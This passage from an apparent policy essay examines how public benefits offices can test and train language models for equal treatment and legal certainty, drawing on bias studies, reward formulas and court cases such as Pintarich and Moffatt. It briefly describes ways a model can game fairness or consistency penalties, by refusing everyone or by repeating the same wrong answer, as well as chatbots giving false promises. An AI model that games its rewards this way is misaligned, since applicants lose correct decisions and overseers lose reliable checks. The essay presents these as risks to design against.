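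The most detailed evidence on file summaries comes from a London School of Economics study, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman took 617 care records from a London local authority and made a gender-swapped version of each. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 14,808 pairs of summaries.

Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma mentioned physical health about 5% more often for men and described their needs more bluntly. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Its summary of one record listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 when the person was a man, but only "health complications" when the person was a woman. Invented diagnoses were extremely rare, so the difference came mainly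 from what Gemma left out.

Care managers allocate services by need, so such omissions could plausibly reduce the care that women receive. But Rickman did not measure decisions, and both models are small and date from 2024. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found little bias in summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, though both favoured some groups when forced to make decisions. An office can't safely infer from either study how its own model will behave.

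Evidence on decisions suggests that the risk is greatest where officials have discretion. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 15 pairs of emergency call transcripts that differed in a sign of religion, gender or race. Each model assigned every version one of five priority levels, 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 classifications. The sign shifted the priority by an average of 0.015 levels in calls about violence in progress and 0.207 levels in ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument.

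A matched test for a benefits office should therefore concentrate on files where the guidance leaves "good cause" open. If the test consists mostly of applications that the guidance settles, the model will look fair because it had little room to treat applicants differently. The office should also examine types of case separately. In the dispatch study, signs that a person was Muslim raised the average priority of a call about an abandoned bag but lowered it for the call about the man at the monument. These effects would partly cancel out in an overall average.

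Removing an applicant's name doesn't remove every clue to identity. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed real chatbot conversations by 1,396 people before questions about eligibility for American benefits, among other subjects. Each benefits question supplied all the relevant facts. Both models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, answered differently depending on the earlier writer's ethnicity and gender, and Qwen3 was much more sensitive on benefits. The conversations also differed in topic, so writing style may not explain the whole effect. The study measured shifts in the probability of "yes", many of which may not change the actual answer.

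There is some direct but limited evidence on chatbots that authorities already use. Rudzitis and Weißmüller (2025), in *Benchmarking Municipal AI Chatbot Performance*, put 26 prompts to the municipal chatbots in use in the Netherlands and to two commercial models, recording 326 interactions. They report discriminatory responses to "ethnic" usernames. This finding comes from an exploratory reading of the answers, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

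When a model's answers differ between languages, they can affect people before anyone decides their case. According to *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), models gave consistently worse answers to general questions in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, and a check with translated answers indicated that the grader had not caused the gap. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that using English or Chinese influenced which country's institutions seven models assumed. A resident who asks about housing benefit in Chinese may therefore get an answer about the wrong country's rules.

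Even a uniform safeguard can have unequal effects. An office might let a model handle only cases where its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that, on a general benchmark, gpt-6-luna exceeded one such threshold on 59% of items in English but 35% in Welsh. In such an office, Welsh speakers would wait for an official more often, though they might also get more careful decisions.

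### A reward for pairs

An office that finds a tilt can ask its supplier to train against it by scoring the two drafts of a matched pair together:

*R* = (*q*<sub>A</sub> + *q*<sub>B</sub>) / 2 − λ*d*

Here *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> are the drafts' rubric scores, *d* is 1 if their results differ and 0 if they agree, and λ is the size of the penalty. If both drafts score 0.9 and λ is 0.3, the pair receives 0.9 when the results agree and 0.6 when they differ. In the invented test, the penalty would apply to the 14 changed pairs.

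The penalty has to be set carefully. With λ at 0.3, two mediocre letters that score 0.65 and reach the same result beat two good letters that reach different results. The formula also doesn't show which result was wrong, so refusing both versions removes the penalty just as well as excusing both. An official should decide the right result for the changed pairs and add it to the rubric, or the model may become equally harsh to everyone.

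Training on pairs roughly doubles the number of responses to write and grade for each case. Demir and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of general and health-related requests that differed only in race or gender. The model wrote 16 responses to each version, or 32 per pair, and their most careful method scored every response twice. Each training run took about 30 hours on three large graphics processors. A supplier could afford that, but training a model the size of those behind commercial assistants would cost far more.

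Their penalty grows with the gap between the average rewards of the two versions:

*L* = ½(μ − μ′)²

where μ and μ′ are those averages. This suits open-ended advice, where a worse answer should earn a lower reward. It would miss the tilt in the benefits example, because well-written refusals and awards both average 0.9. A benefits office has to include the result itself in the penalty, as *d* does.

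The grader can also be biased. The reward model in this experiment scored identical responses higher in 69% of comparisons when the request mentioned a white person rather than a Black person, and in 74% when it mentioned a man rather than a woman. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. Demir and colleagues addressed the reward model's bias by swapping the demographic words in one set of responses and scoring both sets under the same request. An office could more simply hide the applicant's name from the grader when no criterion depends on it.

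Ordinary training made the model more helpful but also increased the effect of race and gender on its yes-or-no decisions. The pair methods slowed that increase and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but none prevented it. Doubling the penalty in the most careful method reduced the effect further but made the responses worse. The office would still have to repeat the matched test after training.

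Blinding, which means withholding details such as race or gender from the model, is an alternative that takes fewer resources. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that telling a model to ignore a person's race or gender did not work and occasionally backfired. Models decided more fairly when they could consult a copy of themselves that had never received the information. An office could give the model a file without names or titles, let it propose a result, and have ordinary software add the names and titles to the letter afterwards. Writing style may still reveal the applicant's identity, and some of the removed details may be legally relevant.

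### Differences that should count

Equal treatment also requires a public authority to treat different cases differently, and a model can pass every matched test by ignoring the details of the file. Many fairness tests reward this. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 defined fairness as treating every group alike. Its own test set includes questions on American law where group membership matters. For example, a shop that bans headwear can turn away a job applicant in a baseball cap more easily than one in a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

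They use two measures, which an office can adapt. The first is the share of necessary distinctions that the model makes, and the second is the share of its distinctions that are correct. Suppose an office tests a model on 100 pairs of cases in which the hospital dates change from 3–5 February to 25 February–12 March, which should change the result, and on 100 pairs that differ only in an irrelevant feature. If the model correctly changes its result in 70 of the first 100 pairs and wrongly changes it in 10 of the second 100, it makes 70% of the necessary distinctions, and 87.5% of its distinctions (70 of 80) are correct. A model that refused everyone would make no wrong distinctions, but it would also make none of the necessary ones.

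In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that models default to treating groups identically because it is easier. They had ten models decide whether a difference between groups mattered before answering. This method was the best at recognizing relevant differences in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations. However, correcting a model's first step did not always improve its final decision, so an office that uses two steps should test both.

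The first step is a legal judgment, and somebody has to make it before training starts. For the late applications, the labels might look like this:

| Difference between two files | Expected results | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's sex or ethnic origin | Same | Discrimination law; equal treatment |
| Typed or handwritten explanation | Same | Equal treatment |
| Hospital stay weeks before the deadline, or across it | Different | Benefit rule; guidance |
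| The applicant's own illness, or a dying parent's | Open | An official, until a court or new guidance settles it |

The penalty for differing results should apply only to pairs marked "same". For pairs marked "different", the formula can be reversed so that *d* is 1 when the results agree. Demir and colleagues sorted their 2,582 pairs similarly, into 1,737 that called for the same response, 379 that called for different ones and 466 where either was acceptable. When they trained on all three kinds but penalized differences only in the same-response pairs, the model still adapted properly where the difference mattered. They acknowledge that people can dispute the labels.

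Labels from general research won't always fit the law. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) separates attributes that should not influence a decision from those, such as age, that a model may use in context. EU discrimination law protects age, yet many benefits lawfully depend on it, so an office can label age only after reading the rule for the particular benefit.

Swapping a feature can also change the case itself. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because the swapped versions would not have described comparable situations. If Ms Berg had been in hospital with complications of pregnancy, her file would have no male equivalent, and penalising the model for treating an artificial pair differently could train it to disregard the complications.

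Too much uniformity can harm the people equal treatment is supposed to protect. Ma and Eckhard (2026), in *Evaluating Inequality in Public Service Encounters in the Age of AI*, call this "algorithmic rigidity". For example, a person who writes in broken German may need shorter sentences to understand the same rule. Ma and Eckhard designed an audit of 12 German municipal and job-centre chatbots that varies the user's gender, migration background and command of the language across 8,640 interactions. A test for public chatbots should require the same substance in each answer but allow the wording to adapt to the user.

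### The authority's own practice

Ms Berg can also compare herself with people the office has already excused. To check a draft against past practice, officials first list the features that make two late applications alike, such as the reason for the delay, the time between recovery and application, and the evidence supplied. Software then retrieves the closest earlier decisions, and the model's note to the official gives their results. The draft passes if it follows those results or identifies a relevant difference. Searching by text similarity alone would be unreliable because two nearly identical letters may differ in the one date that decides the case.

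Following past practice is not always lawful. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that nobody can rely on an unlawful act committed in someone else's favour. If the office excused Mr Holm by mistake, Ms Berg generally can't demand the same mistake. Under section 4:82 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, an authority also can't justify a decision merely by citing its established practice unless it has set that practice out in a policy rule. Section 4:84 requires the authority to depart from a policy rule where special circumstances would make the consequences disproportionate. A reward for matching past results would therefore need an exception for files with unusual facts, and an official would have to judge which files those are.

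An office may also have no single practice to follow. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reviews studies that reported large disparities in asylum grant rates within and between American immigration courts. One of them, *Refugee Roulette*, analysed almost 80,000 cases that 17 busy courts decided between 2000 and 2004. Some of the variation may come from differences between the cases, so an office should give the same sample of files to several caseworkers before treating its archive as a standard. If they disagree about Ms Berg's file, a model trained on their past decisions will learn some mixture of their habits, and the office will still have to choose a rule.

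Archives may also lack the information Ms Berg most needs. The Dutch exception often lets an office omit its reasons for an award, so the record may show that the office excused Mr Holm's late application but not whether it did so because of his hospital stay. Later comparisons would be possible only if the official who excuses a late application noted why.

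## Specifying legal certainty, and when a wrong message binds the authority

Even if the office settles on one reading of "good cause", its chatbot may give Ms Berg a different answer from the one it gave her neighbour the day before. Legal certainty requires that people can predict the answers, that the answers stay the same until someone has a reason to change them, and that people who act on a wrong answer have some protection. The office can test the model for predictability and stability. Whether people are protected when they rely on a wrong answer depends mostly on the law, but also on how the message is worded.

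### Predictability

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the deadline correctly 95% of the time, and each error is independent of the others. If 20 people ask, the chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A single test run will usually miss such a flaw. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats one run as only a sample, and estimates the chance of *k* correct runs in a row as *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the chance that one run is correct. By the same arithmetic, even 20 test runs would reveal no error 36% of the time. The office would need 59 runs of the question for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

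The calculation assumes that errors occur at random. But a chatbot could have the same accuracy if it got the same one of every 20 questions wrong each time and always answered the other 19 correctly.

| | Random errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of questions it answers correctly five times out of five | 77% | 95% |
| Chance that 20 people with the same question include someone misinformed | 64% | 5% |
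| Number misinformed when that happens | Usually one or two | All 20 |

An error that a model makes every time is easier to find and correct than one it makes only sometimes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent with 60% accuracy, which is far more manageable if it always succeeds on the same tasks than if it succeeds unpredictably. But until the office finds a consistent error, everyone who asks the affected question gets the wrong answer. Tests that repeat a question should therefore check whether the answers are correct as well as whether they agree. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, separates cases where every attempt gives the right verdict from cases where every attempt gives the same wrong one.

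Averages can hide a lot of variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on the same tests. Its overall score varied little, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found the same problem in law. They took 500 American appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models 20 times per case which party should win, with the settings as consistent as possible. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The cases were chosen to be hard, and the models date from 2024.

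Newer models still vary from one attempt to the next, and how much they vary depends on the task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts whenever it succeeded on any. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on that group and steadier on another, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. An office therefore can't infer from a general benchmark how consistently a model will handle late applications.

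A legal expert reviewed pairs of conflicting answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight they gave the same arguments. A reward based on the quality of each letter can give a well-reasoned award and a well-reasoned refusal the same score. The average score then doesn't show whether the model excuses Ms Berg always, never or half the time, and training doesn't push the model toward one result.

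A supplier could add a penalty for disagreement between runs of the same file:

*R* = *q* − λ(1 − *s*)

Here *q* is the average rubric score, *s* is the share of runs that reach the most common result, and λ is the size of the penalty. If 14 of 20 drafts refuse Ms Berg, *s* is 0.7. With *q* at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, the reward falls to 0.75. This penalty resembles the one for matched pairs and has the same weakness, which is that a model can avoid it by reaching the same wrong result every time.

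In daily use, the office can instead have the model prepare each file five times and send any file with conflicting results to an official. For a file on which the model's results split 70 to 30, this would reveal the conflict about 83% of the time. But five matching results don't prove that the law is clear. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found little overlap between the questions on which their three models were unstable, so consistent results may depend more on the model than on the question.

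The wording of a question shouldn't change the answer either, so "Can I still apply?" and "Is my application too late?" should get the same rule and the same exception. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model give the same information however people phrase a request. The office should also compare the chatbot's answers with the output of the model that drafts its decisions, because a consistent chatbot doesn't help Ms Berg predict her decision if the drafting model applies "good cause" differently.

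### Stability over time

Legal certainty allows an authority to change its interpretation of a rule, but people should be able to find out that it has. A model update can change the interpretation without anyone at the office deciding to change it. For example, the new model might accept a relative's illness as good cause where the old one did not.

To control this, the office first fixes the version it uses, including the model, its instructions, its settings and the documents it searches. Many chatbots look up official pages before they answer, so an edited page can change the answer even if the model stays the same. Contracts should also cover model changes, since a supplier may otherwise replace the model on its own schedule.

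Before each update, the office runs a regression test to check whether the new version has broken anything that worked before. It keeps a fixed set of cases with answers that lawyers have approved, runs both versions on every case several times, and compares the results case by case, because a higher overall score can hide new errors. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* reports that the assessed accuracy of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, rose from 76% in an early benchmark to 90%. On a fixed set of 100 questions, a new version could achieve the same rise by correcting 20 wrong answers and getting six questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. Someone who asked one of those six questions before and after the update would get a correct answer and then a wrong one.

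*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired statistical tests for this kind of comparison. One compares the number of successful runs on each task under two settings, so it can detect a partial decline, such as when the old version answers a question correctly 20 times out of 20 and the new one only 15. For a legal test, an official should also read every answer that changed and classify it as a correction, a new error or a change of interpretation.

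If a changed answer reflects a change of interpretation, someone with the power to make that change should approve it, and the office should announce it with a starting date. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, recommend that American agencies put effective dates on their automated tools' statements and keep a public archive that explains changes. When the law itself changes, the office must revise the approved answers in the frozen set, or the test will mark the new model's correct answers as wrong.

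### When advice creates a legitimate expectation

Suppose the chatbot told Ms Berg on 27 February that the office accepts applications up to two weeks late. She waited until 13 March to apply, and the office refused her application. Her claim would be much weaker if the chatbot had told her this on 10 March, because the answer couldn't have caused her to miss a deadline that had already passed.

The protection of legitimate expectations is meant for cases like this, but it conflicts with the principle that officials must follow the statute. The conflict is mild when the office has discretion, because it could honour the chatbot's answer by treating the misinformation as "good cause", without breaking the benefit rule. If the statute barred every late application, the office could honour the answer only by breaking the statute.

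Legal systems resolve that conflict differently. The EU's Court of Justice looks for precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source, and doesn't protect an expectation that contradicts a clear provision of EU law. English courts require a clear promise without relevant qualifications. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could live in a particular home for life. But English courts generally won't order an authority to do what a statute forbids.

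Dutch law protects the citizen somewhat more. In a 2019 case about a roof terrace in Amsterdam, the highest general administrative court asked whether the citizen could reasonably understand a statement as a commitment, whether the statement was attributable to the competent authority, and whether other interests outweighed the expectation. If other interests prevail, the authority may have to pay compensation. The Dutch Supreme Court has accepted since 1978 that an expectation can prevail over the strict application of a tax statute, although it protects reliance on general information less readily than reliance on a commitment in an individual case.

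In Germany, a promise to issue a particular decision binds an authority only if it is in writing. The social courts have also developed a claim that can put a person in the position they would have been in with correct advice, provided the law allows the authority to produce that result. Ms Berg would want this remedy, because a claimant who missed a deadline after wrong advice can sometimes be treated as if they had applied on time.

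American law is much stricter about public money. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired welder asked federal staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and they gave him an outdated limit. He followed their advice and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that the statute denied him. Cauble (2025) writes in *Exceptional Cases* that people in the United States still have limited legal recourse when informal guidance, including automated guidance, misleads them.

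### The tax office letter in *Pintarich*

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a computer-generated letter bound the tax office. Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, roughly A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest, which it had the power to do.

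An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with Pintarich by telephone. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that the tax office wanted A$821,762.75 in tax while it considered the request about interest. Pintarich recalled hearing that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano entered some information into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced a letter dated 8 December. It read, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", and described this "payout figure" as including an estimated interest charge. Celantano had not read the letter before it was sent and could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid the full sum on time.

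The tax office then continued to consider his request, and in May 2015 it refused most of the request and demanded another A$344,604.90. It later described the December letter as an error, and in 2016 it cancelled part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already cancelled the rest in December 2014 and could not decide the matter again.

He lost by two judges to one. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter naturally read as saying that the payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a "mental process" that leads to a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. He had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it, despite the letter.

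The majority accepted that people might see this as unfair and that it could make official letters less dependable. They thought such cases were unlikely to arise often, and noted that an authority would usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect a conclusion it had reached.

Justice Kerr dissented, disagreeing about both the law and how often such cases were likely to arise. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when automated systems already make decisions without human thought. His test was whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist mistypes, and the official signs without checking. The authority could not disown that letter by pointing to what the official had meant. He also noted that the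 ruling might harm the bank, which had lent money because of the letter.

*Pintarich* did not settle whether reliance alone could have bound the tax office. On appeal, Mr Pintarich tried to add arguments based on contract and on estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement another person relied on. The court refused to consider them because the tax office might have presented different evidence if he had raised them at trial. In October 2018, the High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

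Critics focused on the practical result. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) found the question of whether a decision existed intellectually engaging but "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system. A senior tax official called the refusal to cancel the interest "a bad look". *‘It is a bad look’* took its title from that remark and found it hard to dispute. Lian reports in *A bad look* that when senators questioned the tax office about the case, one objected that people should be able to rely on government letters without learning afterwards that a computer had generated them.

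Some Australian statutes treat certain computer decisions as decisions of the agency, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted in late 2024 on a general framework for automated decisions. Such provisions might not have helped Pintarich, because nobody had authorised a computer to decide about his interest. The error arose in a letter that a human official was responsible for.

A language model makes that situation more likely because it may write a new promise in any letter, whereas a template has fixed sentences that somebody can check once. If an official means to refuse Ms Berg but signs an unread draft that awards the benefit, the majority's reasoning would let the office argue that no award exists. The office might even find its evidence in the log it keeps to prove proper care. The requirement that a person think about a case protects applicants from unconsidered refusals, but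 it can also release the authority from a favourable decision that nobody thought about.

The specification can at least reduce the number of such letters. If the official records the decision before the model drafts the letter, a gate can require every amount, date and promise in the letter to match that record. In Pintarich's case, this check would have stopped the letter, because the letter offered to settle for A$839,115.43 with interest included, while Celantano's figure was A$821,762.75 with interest still open.

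### Compensation in *Moffatt*

Private companies have had less success in denying responsibility for their systems' answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

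Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

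Pintarich argued that a public power had already been used in his favour, whereas Moffatt needed only to show that careless information had caused him a loss. The tribunal in *Moffatt* therefore didn't have to find a mental process behind the chatbot's answer. This suggests that a claim for compensation may help a citizen even where the authority can't lawfully grant what its chatbot promised. But *Moffatt* is a small claims ruling about a business and its customer, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on. A public authority might owe a narrower duty of care and would probably present a better defence.

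Courts elsewhere have reached mixed results in private disputes. According to the law firm CMS, a German court in May 2026 held a company responsible for its chatbot's false statements about its directors' specialist titles, and allowed an appeal because the question was new. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court in China refused to enforce an AI platform's offer to pay a user 100,000 yuan. The chatbot had given the wrong location for a university campus and offered the money as a wager that it was right. Such an absurd wager is much harder to rely on than an ordinary-looking statement about a refund or a deadline.

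### Who bears the risk of simple answers

Most people who receive wrong guidance never reach a court. Blank and Osofsky reviewed automated guidance tools across the US federal government, interviewed officials, and found that the tools sometimes present unsettled law as clear, add the agency's own gloss, and leave out exceptions and requirements. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for clear explanations that hide the law's complexity without reducing it. The full law still applies to anyone who follows the simple explanation.

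They accept that the tools bring benefits, since agencies have limited staff and many people will not read a statute. But the benefits and risks fall unevenly. Someone with a lawyer can discover an exception the guidance omits, while for most people the official explanation is binding in practice. They are also concerned, according to the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing, that people may rely on automated guidance more heavily than on a leaflet because it seems tailored to them.

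A chatbot's errors can be favourable or unfavourable to the user. In an example Cauble discusses, an online tool of the IRS, the US tax agency, may mislead a graduate with an overly favourable answer about whether the cost of an MBA is deductible. The graduate will find out if the agency later demands the tax, but an unfavourable error may never be discovered. If the chatbot tells Ms Berg that the office refuses late applications and omits the exception for good cause, she may not apply. She would then have no decision to challenge and no reason to suspect that she should have sought one.

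Auditors have found that authorities often know little about how well their tools work. TIGTA, the Treasury's tax inspector, found in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) that the IRS had not assessed the accuracy of the chat tools in its debt collection service. The auditors identified 29 responses in which the automated chatbot gave insufficient information. Its answers were preprogrammed, so generative AI was not at fault. The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations.

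Canada's Auditor General put six questions to Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, and it answered two accurately. Other public AI tools answered five accurately, according to the audit passage in Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). Six questions are too few to give a reliable accuracy rate, but the comparison is useful because Charlie is rule-based, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), and a rule-based system can be perfectly predictable and still give everyone the same wrong answer.

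Human staff would not necessarily have done better than the chatbot. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* reports that staff answered general questions about individual taxes accurately only 17% of the time. The agency has since moved the chatbot, Charlie, to generative AI, and the new version scored about 90% in tests before release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. Taxpayers bear the risk of the remaining errors. Stadig, writing for the Canadian law firm Gowling WLG, argues that the audit gives them reason to doubt that relying on the agency's advice in good faith will protect them from liability.

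### Disclaimers and criteria for an answer

Authorities commonly respond to this risk with a disclaimer. A notice that answers "may contain errors" can help the authority in court, because a legitimate expectation usually requires a clear and unqualified assurance. It helps the reader much less. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and shows the same warning under every answer, the reader can't tell from the warning which 10% are wrong. Ms Berg could check every answer against the statute, but she would then have little reason to use the chatbot.

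Links to sources are more useful. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that users in the British government's pilots expected accuracy warnings and valued features that let them check an answer at its source. It also says that inaccurate answers often addressed only part of a question. A link helps with that only if the reader suspects that something is missing. *Moffatt* also suggests that linking to the correct page won't always protect an organisation whose chatbot contradicts that page.

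Blank and Osofsky propose combining disclaimers with stronger protection for users. People could hold an agency to statements they had reasonably relied on, if those statements didn't depend on the user's answers to questions. Reasonable reliance would also be a defence against penalties, even when the guidance was tailored. People could download a record of the exchange, and the tool would display a notice when its guidance departs from formal law or when that law is unsettled. This would move part of the risk back to the agency, which is better placed to correct the tool, but it might also make agencies more reluctant to offer guidance.

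Several of these proposals can become criteria for a chatbot's answers:

| Criterion | Gate or degree | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The answer gives the rule and any exception that could apply | Gate | Comparison with the benefit rule |
| It identifies what is uncertain and why | Degree | Settled and open questions in the frozen set |
| It names the source and the date of the version used | Gate | Software check against the document |
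| For an individual case, it points to a procedure that produces a binding answer | Gate | Comparison with the office's list of procedures |
| Its substance stays the same across runs and phrasings | Gate, with a threshold | Repeated runs |
| The user can save the exchange, and the office keeps a copy with the model version | Gate | System log |

The last row concerns the service rather than the text, but it can decide a dispute. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without one, Ms Berg might be unable to prove what the office told her on 27 February, and rerunning her question on a newer model wouldn't reproduce the old answer.

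The criterion on uncertainty needs the most care. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested general-purpose models with more than 22,000 questions about public services. Numiko's *Do public bodies have a duty to ensure LLM answers are correct* reports that the models rarely admitted that they didn't know. Rewarding every expression of doubt would produce the opposite fault, a chatbot that won't confirm even the date of the deadline. The test set therefore needs settled questions that call for a plain answer as well as open ones. A good answer to Ms Berg on 10 March might read:

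> The deadline was 1 March. The office can still accept a late application if you had good cause, and illness may count if it kept you from applying. I can't tell you whether it will count in your case. I suggest applying now and enclosing documents that show when you were ill. The office will then send you a decision, which you can challenge. Source: sections 12 and 13 of the benefit rule, in the version that applied on 10 March.

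This answer promises very little, so it probably creates no legitimate expectation that the office will excuse her. An authority could exploit that by training its chatbot never to commit, which would lower its legal risk and leave people no better able to plan. Referring people to a binding procedure prevents this only if one exists and is quick enough to use. Some tax authorities issue advance rulings, but many benefit offices have no equivalent. For Ms Berg, the nearest substitute is to apply, because the office must then decide her case.

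## What is lost when legal norms become preference judgments

Writing criteria for four legal duties takes a lot of work. An office could instead show lawyers pairs of draft letters, ask which is better, and train a reward model on their choices. Because the lawyers know the law, the model should learn some of it this way. But a choice between two letters contains much less information than a legal judgment about either of them.

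### The missing threshold

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the rewards of two drafts for the same file, the probability that an annotator (a person who compares outputs) prefers *a* is

*P*(*a* ≻ *b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−[*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]</sup>)

This is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

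Only the difference matters. Adding the same constant *c* to every reward for Ms Berg's file therefore changes nothing:

[*r*(*a*) + *c*] − [*r*(*b*) + *c*] = *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)

Rewards of 2 and 1 fit the lawyers' choices exactly as well as rewards of −8 and −9, because only the difference between them affects the fit. A letter becomes lawful at some point on the scale, but no number of comparisons can locate that point. Adding a different constant to the rewards in each file also leaves the fit unchanged, so giving a letter to Ms Berg a reward of 3 and a letter to Mr Holm a reward of 2 doesn't show that hers is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

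Suppose a lawyer compares the original refusal, which mentions only the deadline, with a version that adds a sentence of sympathy. Neither version addresses the discharge letter, and a court could annul either. The lawyer has to choose one and chooses the kinder version, which then enters the training data labeled as preferred, just as a lawful letter would.

The same problem arises when an office generates many drafts and sends the one with the highest reward. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable responses selected this way more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting annotators reject every candidate. The reward can then have a fixed zero point:

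*R*(*a*) = ln [*P*(choose *a*) / *P*(reject all)]

A positive reward means that annotators would choose the draft more often than they would reject everything on offer. In a test with film reviews, a system that withheld its answer when no candidate passed made 70% fewer false acceptances. A benefits office could send a case to an official when no draft passes.

The zero point is easy to distort. Suppose lawyers see one draft at a time and reject 60%, and the supplier discards rejections until they make up 20% of the data. By Rho and Lee's correction, discarding them multiplies every draft's apparent odds of acceptance by six. A draft that lawyers would accept 20% of the time then scores as if they would accept it 60% of the time.

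Even with clean data, the threshold measures what annotators will tolerate, which Rho and Lee expect to vary with the request. That suits a chatbot, because people forgive more in a poem than in a factual answer. But the legal minimum for a refusal doesn't drop when the file is difficult or the lawyer has already rejected ten drafts that morning. The office would have to tell its lawyers to reject any letter they consider unlawful and accept the rest, even those they dislike.

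### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose three annotators read three drafts and Ms Berg's file, which now includes a doctor's note. Draft A explains the rule most fully but ignores the note. Draft B deals with every document but is hard to read. Draft C is very clear and mentions the note, but barely explains the result. Each annotator cares most about a different quality.

| Annotator's priority | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
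|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A | B | C |
| Care | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

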